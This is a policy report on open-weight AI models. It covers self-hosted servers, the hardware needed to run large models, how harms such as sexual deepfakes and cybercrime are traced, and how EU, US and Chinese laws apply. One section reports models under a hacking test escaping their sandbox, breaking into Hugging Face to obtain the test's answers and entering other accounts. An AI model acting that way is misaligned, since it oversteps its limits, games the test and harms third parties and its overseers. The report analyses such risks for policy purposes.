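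Insecure Stack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* reports that a search on Shodan, an index of internet-connected devices, found more than 25,000 servers in April 2026, about 7,600 of them in the European Union. The same search had found 1,139 in September 2025. Most of the apparent growth was in Shodan's coverage, though the writer doubts that better indexing could explain a 22-fold rise. Xu and colleagues' daily scans were finding more than 10,000 servers throughout 2025, so the September figure was far too low. In May 2026, Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* reported about 300,000 servers. That is so far above the daily scans that it looks more like a running total than a count of servers live at one moment.

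Scans also miss many servers. Censys' *Ollama Drama*, which covered every port, found 10,600 servers, over a quarter of them on ports other than the usual one. If that proportion held in February 2026, the 16,059 servers on the last day of the study by Xu and colleagues would imply at least 21,400 across all ports. The scans also don't detect servers behind firewalls or those running programs other than Ollama, such as vLLM. All of these studies should miss a bank that has set up its server properly, so they are better at counting careless operators than organisations.

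The scans also cannot reliably distinguish companies from hobbyists. One SentinelLABS classification put 56 per cent of servers on telecom networks, which include home broadband, while another put 32 per cent on telecom or residential networks. Most of the models the scans found were fairly weak. The most common model in the study by Xu and colleagues was SmolLM2, whose smallest version takes up 271 megabytes and would fit on an old phone. SentinelLABS found that the most common model size was 8 to 14 billion weights, on 26 per cent of servers.

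Cloud companies are in a better position to act on these machines than the scanners are. Ten of them account for 47 per cent of the exposure Xu and colleagues recorded, weighted by days online, and each can identify its customers and shut down a rented machine. Appeals to the owners would probably achieve less. Of the servers Xu and colleagues tracked that ran Ollama versions with known security flaws, at most 2.9 per cent had upgraded by the end of the study.

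### Personal machines

People who run models on their own laptops and desktops are the hardest to count. Cyera reports 100 million downloads of Ollama from Docker's public library by May 2026. Automated repeat downloads inflate this number, and it leaves out everyone who used the ordinary installer. Many Docker users are setting up servers, so it is unclear whether the figure mostly reflects servers or personal computers.

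About three quarters of the hub downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion weights. Models of this size fit on a good laptop, so their popularity may reflect home use, although companies use plenty of them too. The number of people who have run one at home is probably in the millions, but that is a guess, because a downloaded model works without an internet connection and produces no traffic for anyone to measure.

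### Which models fit at home

The size of this group matters less if the most dangerous models are too big for its machines. The main limit is memory. A model with N weights, each stored in b bits, needs roughly

Memory in bytes = N × b / 8

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. ZimaSpace's *How to Run Kimi K3 Locally* calculates that they take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, 2.8 at 8 bits and 1.4 at 4 bits. Moonshot released K3 at about 4 bits, but the cloud company Hyperstack measured the files at 1,561 gigabytes. They are larger than the 4-bit figure because they also contain scaling factors and other data. The computer needs more memory for the conversation. K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights for any one token, which requires much less calculation but only slightly less memory, since the next token may need different weights.

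| Model and version | Size | Hardware that can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, as released | 1,561 GB | 8 Nvidia B300 chips, or 32 of the older H100s |
| Kimi K3, about 2 bits per weight | 861 GB | Four linked Mac Studios with 2 TB of memory in total |
| Kimi K3, about 1 bit per weight | 594 GB | A 512 GB Mac Studio linked to a 128 GB device |
| Kimi K2.6, as released | 610 GB | 8 Nvidia H200 chips, or 4 B300s |
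| Kimi K2.6, about 2 bits per weight | 350 GB | One 512 GB Mac Studio |
| A model with 8 billion weights, at 4 bits | About 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |

The full K3 needs data-centre hardware, which anyone can rent. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) recommends eight B300 chips or eight of AMD's MI355X. Hyperstack's guide describes running K3 on 32 H100s for $64 an hour, so a 40-hour week would cost $2,560. The renter loads the weights and sends the prompts privately, while the cloud company supplies the machine and normally has no reason to look at how it is used. Someone can therefore run K3 in a data centre without using any of the 19 hosts or being subject to their safety measures.

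Compression makes it possible for a wealthy enthusiast to run K3, but it lowers the model's quality. Unsloth reports about 90 per cent accuracy for its 2-bit version. The 1-bit version keeps about 79 per cent of the original's accuracy at predicting the next token, according to KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, and small errors can add up over a long task. Even the 1-bit version is too large for a single 512 GB Mac Studio. The previous model fits on that machine, as Unsloth's *Kimi K2.6* guide gives 350 GB for the 2-bit version.

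A computer without enough memory to hold a model's weights can read them from its disk as needed. Faizee's *Kimi K3 GGUF* describes an Apple computer with 64 GB of memory that ran K3 this way at about 16 seconds per token. A 500-word answer would take around three hours, and K3 would usually generate many more tokens of reasoning first. That is too slow for most purposes, but perhaps not for someone who needs the answer to one dangerous question.

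Smaller models are more practical at home, and they are not far behind. In September 2026 Mozilla compared the best open models for each class of hardware on a general index of ability. The best model that fitted on a single server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best for a single graphics chip scored 23 points below it.

Whether a dangerous copy of a model has to run in a data centre depends on how capable it must be to cause harm. If only the newest open models at full quality are capable enough, nearly every usable copy will be on rented or company hardware. If last year's abilities are enough, someone can run a copy at home, where no cloud company can turn it off.

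| Who runs the model | Estimated number | Visibility to a regulator | Who could switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial hosts | 19 for Kimi K3 on OpenRouter; probably somewhat over 100 for all models | High: named companies with public prices, though some give no country | The host, or the data centre it rents from |
| Organisations with their own servers | Unknown; 10,000 to 17,000 exposed Ollama servers on a typical day in 2025, some of them run by individuals | Low from outside, but cloud companies know who rents their machines | The cloud company if the server is rented; otherwise only the owner |
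| Individuals on personal machines | Unknown; probably millions, nearly all running small models | Almost none after the download | Only the owner |

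## Finding out which harms come from modified and self-run models

The number of people who modify and run open models is a poor guide to how much harm those people do. Researchers have documented one kind of harm fairly well, which is making sexual images of real people. In fraud and hacking cases, investigators rarely learn which model the offender used, and when they do, it is usually one that its developer runs.

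### Four steps of attribution

Suppose a finance clerk pays a false invoice after a convincing phone call in the manager's voice. To blame this on a modified model, an investigator has to show that the fraudster used AI, identify the model, and show that someone had modified it and that the modification made a difference.

Even showing that the fraudster used AI can be hard. A good mimic and a good voice model may sound the same, and few people record their phone calls. In hacking cases, investigators used to infer a lot about attackers from their skill. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes individuals running campaigns that a year earlier would have required many skilled people, and concludes that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an attack.

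Identifying the model usually requires records from whoever ran it. When Hugging Face first reported the summer's break-in, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July, it had recovered more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. But it still did not know whether the AI agent behind them ran on a hosted model whose limits someone had bypassed or on an open-weight model without limits. Five days later OpenAI (2026), whose security team had noticed the unusual activity internally, announced that the models were its own. If the agent had run on a rented machine with no developer watching, investigators might still not know which kind of model it used.

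If the police seize the fraudster's computer and find a model on it, someone has to compare its weights with the original's to tell whether it was modified. That is possible only if the file still exists. Often nobody asks which model was used or whether anyone had changed it. Williams and colleagues note that news coverage tends to focus on the misuse of an AI system and leave out these details.

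The modification may also have made no difference. The original model might have imitated the manager just as well, or the fraudster might have got round its safeguards with a cleverly worded request. An investigator can test the first possibility by giving the original model the same task. If it complies, the weakness is its developer's, and a rule for modifiers would not have helped.

These failures compound, so if each of the four steps had an even chance of success, investigators would fully trace only one case in 16. A short list of proven cases is therefore to be expected whether harm from modified models is rare or fairly common.

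In March 2025, Williams and colleagues called verified cases "surprisingly scarce". They thought it plausible that modified models were behind some of the deepfakes in the news, but they could not show it. Better evidence on deepfakes appeared two months later.

### Sexual deepfakes

In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt looked for downloadable models fine-tuned to produce images of a particular real person. They began with Civitai, a hub for image models, and collected the records of every model that its uploader had labelled as depicting a celebrity. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 such models, which users had downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. Four-fifths were adapters, which take about 15 minutes to make on a powerful home computer.

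The researchers then examined derivatives of two popular families of open-weight image models on Civitai and Hugging Face. After removing rarely used models and plain copies, they labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand, using each model's name and description. About 2,080 were deepfake models targeting an identifiable person, and 96 per cent of those targets were women. Civitai hosted nearly 1,900 of them and Hugging Face just under 200. Deepfake models made up 7 per cent of the derivatives in the older family and 29 per cent in the newer one, which had been out for only a few months.

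The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they had to infer each model's purpose from its record. Only about 260 of the 2,080 models had names that pointed to both a real person and sexual content. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that uploaders disguise their models' purpose to stay within the hubs' rules. In the larger Civitai sample, about one model in seven had a suggestive tag.

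This evidence is unusually good on the last two steps of attribution. One of the people targeted had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram. A general image model is unlikely to be able to reproduce the face of someone so obscure, so the likeness came from the fine-tuning. The records don't measure the harm itself, because a download may lead to no images or to thousands.

The records do show which accounts supply the models. On Civitai, 2,804 accounts had uploaded at least one. About half had uploaded only one each. The other 1,400 or so had uploaded 96 per cent of the total, including 975 models from a single account. Action against the busier uploaders would therefore cover most of the models. Monitoring only the most popular models would achieve much less, because the top 100 accounted for under a tenth of downloads.

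The number on Hugging Face may have grown since. The news site 404 Media put it at 5,000 in a July 2025 headline, which Masnick and Moody included in a weekly round-up, *Hugging face stories*. The two counts are hard to compare because Hawkins and colleagues left out rarely used models and all models outside the two families.

People can also make such images without downloading anything, by using the Spaces on Hugging Face's site. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the European non-profit AI Forensics took the models behind the top-ranked image-editing Spaces on 25 June 2026 and gave each an AI-generated picture of a woman with a plain request to undress her. The testers did not try to get round any safeguards. Seven of the top nine models complied. Only 3 per cent of the Spaces that AI Forensics audited showed any sign of checking their output.

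AI Forensics then put up its own Space, which recorded visitors' requests but generated nothing. It received 1,081 submissions within a week, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. The group classed 73 per cent of them as sexual, and 83 per cent of those, or about 655, sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Women were the targets in 95 per cent of cases. About 50 of the sexual requests targeted a minor.

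These requests are the closest thing to observed misuse in either study, because real visitors made them. But they came from people who had found one new, free tool, and one person may have sent many, so they don't measure how much image editing is abusive overall. The test of the nine models also doesn't show whether modification played a role. Some of the seven that complied may have been unmodified, in which case a duty on developers could have addressed the problem.

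Incident databases tend to lose these distinctions. The OECD's monitor, which collects news reports of AI harm, logs the study as an incident under the title *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026), citing the seven tools that complied. The woman in the test picture did not exist. The same Spaces very probably have real victims, but news coverage of a test doesn't create separate entries for them. Estimates of harm based on counts of such entries therefore partly measure tests and press coverage.

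### Cybercrime

The best evidence on cybercrime comes from developers monitoring their own customers. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Its September report covers cases up to August, including a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, according to CyberScoop. In February, SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026) reported that Google had found malware that sends requests to its Gemini model while running. The developers could observe these attacks because the requests passed through their own servers.

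Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) has a somewhat wider view, since it also draws on break-ins that Mandiant, Google's security firm, investigated for clients. In May it described attackers shifting from early experiments with AI to using it on an industrial scale. That description covers AI use in general and gives no share for open or modified models.

Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out that Anthropic can see only the misuse of its own models. More sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid being watched. This could greatly distort the public record. Suppose equal numbers of attackers use closed and self-run models, and investigators identify the model in half of the closed cases but only one in a hundred of the self-run ones. The record would then show 50 attacks with closed models for every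 attack with a self-run one. These detection rates are invented, but because nobody knows the real ones, the 832 banned accounts can't show that closed models are the bigger problem.

Police are better placed than developers to correct this bias, because a seized laptop may contain both the stolen data and the model used to help steal it. But police have to catch someone first, and then have a reason to examine the model.

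According to Lawfare, attackers can't simply ask an open-weight model to carry out a fully automated campaign, but expert users already find flaws and get through other parts of an attack faster with these models. Its example of this faster work is a single hacker who broke into at least 14 companies, but that hacker used closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

The supply of models suited to such work is easier to document than their use. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels advertised that their safeguards had been removed. That is about 0.2 per cent of the models on the hub at the time. A few uploaders marketed theirs for cyberattacks. As evidence that the danger is more than hypothetical, Stokel-Walker cites a laboratory test in which an open-weight model wrote working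 attacks on known browser flaws in 12 per cent of attempts. The test is good evidence of ability, but it involved no victims. The developer of one tool for removing safeguards told Stokel-Walker that the result is just a model that answers questions, and some users no doubt want nothing more.

The 2025 judgement of Williams and colleagues still largely holds for cybercrime. Modified models are plentiful and have obvious uses for attackers, but the public record contains hardly any attacks traced to one.

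### The break-in at Hugging Face

One of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It was running GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype in an environment that was supposed to have no direct internet access. The models found a way out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. OpenAI's later review found that they had also got into four accounts on four other services.

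OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks so that it could measure their full ability. It had also left off the automatic checks that block dangerous requests on its public services. The developer itself had therefore weakened the safeguards on the models involved in the break-in, which is what critics of developer-focused oversight fear modifiers will do. The usual safeguards might have prevented the break-in, but no one has proven this.

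A single incident is weak evidence of how risk divides between developers and everyone else, but it does count against assuming that developers' systems are the safe part of the chain and that danger begins once a model leaves them. It also matters for the long tail. If open models lag in hacking ability by four to seven months, as the UK's AI Security Institute estimated, they will match the closed models of July 2026 around the turn of the year. Anyone able to rent the hardware could then run a model of similar ability with no security team watching.

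### Malware aimed at the long tail

People who modify or self-host models can also be victims. A November 2026 scan of about 3.27 million repositories found five that spread malware in "uncensored" models (those offered without the usual refusals). Users had downloaded them 2,428 times. Only about one repository in 650,000 was found to spread malware this way, but a scan can detect only malware that is online at the time and that its software recognises.

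One upload can also do far more damage than these five. In May 2026 someone published a repository that posed as an official OpenAI project and reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending, Delivered Rust Infostealer* (2026) reports the security firm HiddenLayer's estimate that about 244,000 users downloaded and ran the malicious content in roughly 36 hours. That is 100 times the downloads of the five "uncensored" models together. The number of real victims may be much lower, however. Daily Security Review's *Fake OpenAI Repo Trended on Hugging Face Before Malware Found* explains that attackers can coordinate downloads to push a repository onto the trending list, and those downloads don't harm anyone directly.

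The harm is fairly easy to trace in such cases because the malware is in the repository and the hub has a record of the account that uploaded it. The model's abilities play no part in the harm, so a duty to test modified models for dangerous abilities would not have protected anyone, though ordinary virus scanning might have.

### Harm beyond what other tools allow

Even if investigators trace a harm all the way to a modified model, the offender might have done the same thing with another tool. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore propose judging open models by their marginal risk, the harm they add beyond what closed models and older technology already allow:

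Marginal risk = harm with open models available − harm with only the other tools available

Nobody can observe the second term directly, so Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for estimating the difference and applied them to two cases in February 2024.

| Step | Sexual images of real people | Automatic search for software flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Individuals and online groups target people they know and public figures | Lone hackers, small groups and states look for flaws to exploit |
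| Existing risk without open models | Photo editing and face-swapping; one bot had produced over 100,000 images | Attackers have long had automatic tools |
| Existing defences | Social media platforms can take images down, but the software runs on home computers | Layers of security, rewards for reporting flaws, and the same tools in defenders' hands |
| Evidence of added risk | Fine-tuning lets non-experts depict a chosen person; several real cases | No known malicious use of open models |
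| Ease of new defences | Hard for general models; feasible for models tailored to abuse | AI also helps defenders |
| Assumptions | Models already released will stay in circulation | Defenders keep better access to the best tools |
| Verdict in 2024 | Considerable marginal risk | Low marginal risk |

The verdict on deepfakes still looks right. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, reports that Gemini and ChatGPT refuse the kind of request that seven of the nine Hugging Face models fulfilled. The open models therefore add a great deal for someone whose alternative is one of those chatbots. But a person whom a chatbot has refused may install a mobile app instead. Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026), in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, audited ordinary apps for swapping faces, a technique that can put a real person's face on an explicit image,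 and found most of them unsafe. How far such apps lower the marginal risk of open models depends partly on what the apps run on. Any that use open models are part of that risk, so they should not count as an alternative.

The hacker who broke into 14 companies used two closed models, both released in late 2025. On the AI Security Institute's estimate, the best open models should have matched them by about the middle of 2026, so an open model would then have given the hacker little new ability. But Anthropic and OpenAI could not have noticed the misuse and closed the account, and neither company would have had records of it. That advantage to the hacker is the marginal risk of open models in this case, and its size depends on how well closed developers catch misuse. It may be modest, since they did not prevent at least 14 break-ins, but it would grow if they got better at catching hackers.

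The low rating from 2024 was also based on the assumption that defenders would have better tools than attackers. In July, Hugging Face had to fall back on an open-weight model to analyse the attack, which weakens that assumption, although OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders more access. The six steps also leave out the benefit of having open models available for defence. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method estimates only risk and isn't enough on its own to determine whether a developer should release a model.

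Few people who test models follow this approach fully. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. In November 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reported that most evaluations still did not systematically compare open models with existing tools. It added that a comparison at release is not enough, because later fine-tuning can weaken a model's protections, and proposed predefined triggers for re-evaluating a model.

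The choice of baseline can also hide a gradual rise in risk. If the baseline includes last year's open models, each new release may seem to add very little. Suppose ten successive releases each raise the harm by 5 per cent. A regulator judging them one at a time might pass them all, although together they would raise it by 63 per cent. Measuring every release against the tools of a fixed year would reveal the increase, but it would also blame the newest model for harm that people could already do with older ones, which nobody can withdraw.

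## Checking whom existing AI laws reach

An AI law's definitions determine whom it binds, and a practical way to test them is to check a few typical actors against the text. Suppose a frontier developer has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and earns billions of dollars a year. A start-up fine-tunes an open-weight model, at a tiny fraction of the original cost, and sells the result to the public as a chatbot. A host sells access to the original model unchanged. A hospital runs an unchanged copy to help its staff summarise notes. A hobbyist fine-tunes a small model at home and shares it with nobody.

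Checking whom a law covers means finding out who bears the duties, how large a model must be, which act triggers the duties (training, release or offering a service), what the exemptions are, and whether the law is in force yet. It helps to establish the facts of the case first, because a small change in them can alter the answer. Under Chinese law, for example, a hospital that opens its model to patients is treated differently from one that keeps it for staff.

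### The EU's chapter on general-purpose models

The EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models puts its duties on the "provider". European Commission guidance defines the provider as the organisation that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The provider can be based anywhere. As a rough test, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

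Providers must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model was trained with more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that it poses "systemic risk", meaning that it matches the most advanced models and could seriously affect the EU market or public safety. Its provider must also notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

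The frontier developer has all these duties. The start-up has none of them unless its fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute. The host, the hospital and the hobbyist did not develop the general-purpose model, so this chapter doesn't bind them, though the hospital may have duties under the Act's separate rules for deployers.

The chapter's open-source exemption mainly helps developers. It removes the documentation duties and, for companies outside the EU, the duty to appoint a representative there. Developers must still provide the copyright policy and the data summary. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and details of the model's design, license the model so that people can use, modify and share it, and not monetise it. Models with systemic risk don't qualify.

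Kimi K3 would probably fail on two counts. Its licence requires large hosts to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, which is hard to reconcile with a free licence. It is also probably above the compute threshold. A common rule of thumb for training compute is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, so it would cross 10^25 operations at about 16 trillion tokens. Alibaba reported 36 trillion for its older Qwen3 models. If Moonshot used the same amount, K3 took about 2.2 × 10^25 operations, before counting any reinforcement learning.

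These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The start-up has good but not conclusive grounds to think it is exempt, because the Commission's guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

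### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to a "frontier developer", a person who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, but the person must also have used, or intend to use, that much computing power themselves. A start-up that fine-tunes a very large open model stays outside the law because the compute used to train the original model doesn't count as the start-up's own.

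Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The penalty clause, which allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, covers only these larger developers, so a smaller frontier developer that skipped its transparency report would break the law without facing that fine.

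SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Sexual deepfakes, the best-documented harm from modified models, fall far below this threshold. The law still affects modifiers indirectly, because it defines deployment to include making a model available for modification. A large developer that publishes weights therefore ought to consider what modifiers might do with them. But the law does not make developers liable for downstream misuse, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

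The legislature deliberately left out smaller companies. Its findings acknowledge that their models, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. K3 is an early test of that choice because it is one of the strongest open-weight models in the world but is probably too small for SB 53. By the same rule of thumb, a model of its design would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations. From January 2027, the California Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, and its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page already invites comments.

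Many descriptions of New York's RAISE Act are out of date. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026. According to the text published by the New York State Senate, the amendments repealed the original article and replaced it with a new one. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* still gives a start date of July 2027, but the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments aligned the act with SB 53 and gave the state's financial regulator power to write detailed rules.

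The New York law applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Its duties again fall on developers, not on hosts or hospitals. The largest developers must also file disclosure statements and help fund the office that supervises them. BillTrack50 lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and an exemption for academic research.

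Federal action could still displace both state laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Overriding a state statute takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, not just an executive order, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. The administration's own review of new models is voluntary, so it is unlikely to pre-empt state law.

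### China's rules on services

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide a service to the public in mainland China. They set no minimum for training compute. Providers include individuals and companies that offer access through an API. The measures exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public.

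The start-up and the host are therefore covered if they serve the Chinese public, even if neither has trained a model from scratch. The hospital is exempt while only its staff use the model, but offering patients a chatbot would probably bring it within the rules. The hobbyist is exempt while using the model at home but could become a provider by putting it on a public website. Separate labelling rules from September 2025 also require people who post AI-generated content on Chinese platforms to declare it.

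Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file details with the authorities. Officials apply this rule broadly to public chatbots. A company that builds on a model already on the official register usually completes a lighter local registration.

A laboratory that only publishes weights, with no chatbot or API, is arguably not providing a service, so the measures may not reach it. They also do little about a copy that someone abroad has downloaded.

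### The five actors compared

| Actor | EU chapter on general-purpose models | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | China's generative AI measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Yes, including systemic-risk duties | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it serves the public in China |
| Start-up that fine-tunes an open model | Rarely | No | No | Yes, if it serves the public in China |
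| Host of an unchanged model | No | No | No | Yes, if it serves the public in China |
| Hospital using an unchanged model | No, though other chapters may apply | No | No | No for staff use; probably yes for a patient service |
| Hobbyist at home | No | No | No | No, unless they open it to the public |
| Is prior permission needed? | No | No | No | In practice, for most public chatbots |

The objection's third premise, that rules on developers do not bind the long tail, therefore holds for the EU chapter and both American state laws, except for a few unusually large modifications. It doesn't hold for China, which regulates many downstream companies because they offer services. The table also doesn't cover every law. The start-up and the hospital still have to obey privacy, consumer and medical law, and the hobbyist has to obey computer crime law.

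### Permission or a duty to report

The EU does not license general-purpose models in the strict sense of requiring permission before release, though people often call these laws licensing schemes. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the systemic-risk threshold, or learning that it will, but needn't wait for approval before releasing the model. The Commission can later order a model off the market.

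California's law requires publishing and reporting. New York's is slightly closer to a licence because the largest developers must file statements with a regulator, though they don't have to apply for approval. China's measures come closest because, although they describe an assessment and a filing, in practice a company cannot safely launch a public chatbot until officials have accepted its filing.

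Reporting duties work less well for open-weight models than for closed ones. Under SB 53, a developer may publish its transparency report when it releases a model. People may already have copied an open model's weights by the time an official has read the report.

Even without a general licensing law, the US government has also held back models. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed under pressure in June 2026 to release GPT-5.6 first to a limited group the government had vetted. Export controls forced Anthropic to take two models offline that summer. Both companies could comply because they still held the weights.

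### The fight over open weights in summer 2026

Kimi K3 set off a public fight in July over whether the United States should restrict Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that officials had considered several restrictions in 2025, but colleagues who feared stifling innovation had blocked them all. K3 revived the idea, and The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, summarising New York Times reporting, reports the options that senior officials debated in 2026.

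| Option | When officials considered it | Whom it would mainly have affected |
|---|---|---|
| Trade blacklist (the Commerce Department's Entity List) | 2025 and 2026 | Chinese developers, and American companies that deal with them |
| Order making hosts guarantee security and accept liability for breaches | 2025 | American companies hosting Chinese models |
| Official security warning | 2025 | American companies using the models, by persuasion only |
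| Supply-chain rules | 2025 | Suppliers and users of Chinese open models |
| Financial sanctions | 2026 | Chinese developers |
| Ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers | 2026 | Cloud companies and hosts |
| Limits on models for government use | 2026 | Federal agencies |

Several of these measures would have affected hosts and deployers, which SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not cover. But they would have applied based on the model's country of origin, so an American start-up could have removed the safeguards from an American model and sold it without being subject to any of them.

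The administration's public complaint was about distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale, but defended ordinary distillation as useful. In the same week, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the British and American government testing institutes found K3 significantly weaker at hacking than other frontier models. That finding weakened the security case for urgent action against K3, but it is little evidence of what its successors will be able to do.

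On 24 July Nvidia published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter with 25 signatories including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. The letter argued that open weights let companies build on advanced models cheaply, prevent a few suppliers from controlling the market, and give defenders tools as good as those attackers have. It conceded that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. It proposed tying protections to demonstrated harms and avoiding "premature restrictions". That condition is hard to meet, because investigators can rarely trace harm to a modified model.

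OpenAI and Google signed the letter within days, and Microsoft's copy, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed more than 270 signatories by 3 August. Many were downstream companies, including the hosts Fireworks AI and Together AI, the modifier Unsloth and the deployer DoorDash. They know the benefits of open models first-hand, but they also had a direct commercial interest in the outcome.

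Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) identified Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory that refused to sign. In a post published by Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that the company had ever sought a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would do nothing about misuse, since criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He instead supported tighter controls on chips for China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

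Amodei disagreed with the letter over whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei argued in the post that an attacker with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. The letter's best examples come from software, where a defender can sometimes fix a flaw within hours of finding it. Both sides could be right about their own examples, which is a reason to test for biological and hacking risks separately.

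The reaction was mostly hostile. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, had already accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, argued that Anthropic wanted to ban everything that makes open-weight models good. He compared distillation to learning from other people's work, and warned that restrictions would leave the world building on Chinese models instead of American ones. Sacks later described Amodei's approach as a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Fortune (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, replied that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

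The critics have a point that restrictions on open models would commercially benefit a company that sells only closed ones. But this doesn't settle whether testing is a good idea, and the critics' own side had money at stake too. Amodei's proposal has a bigger weakness in how it would deal with an open-weight model that fails its test. The test gives only a warning if the developer may still publish the model, and if it may not, the test is a licensing requirement that a foreign developer can ignore. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China.

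The administration backed away from a ban and turned to making American models more competitive. Its voluntary framework for reviewing new models, finished in August, expressly places no restrictions on open models after release (Axios, *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). According to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026), officials told companies they might extend the framework to open-weight models. By mid-October, the government had not blacklisted any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

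### Proposals since September

In September a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. The committees warned that anyone can download a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Smalley (2026) writes in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that their 12 recommendations include a "bill of materials" recording the AI in a product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive critical infrastructure.

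Those ideas would put duties on deployers, including firms that use a model unchanged. A hospital with a federal contract might have to find out which model its chatbot supplier had built on. In early December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

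*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei's November 2026 essay, proposes rules for frontier laboratories. The plan would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A laboratory might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The power to block training would bring American law much closer to licensing for frontier developers. The plan would not change the rules for the start-up, the host, the hospital or the hobbyist.

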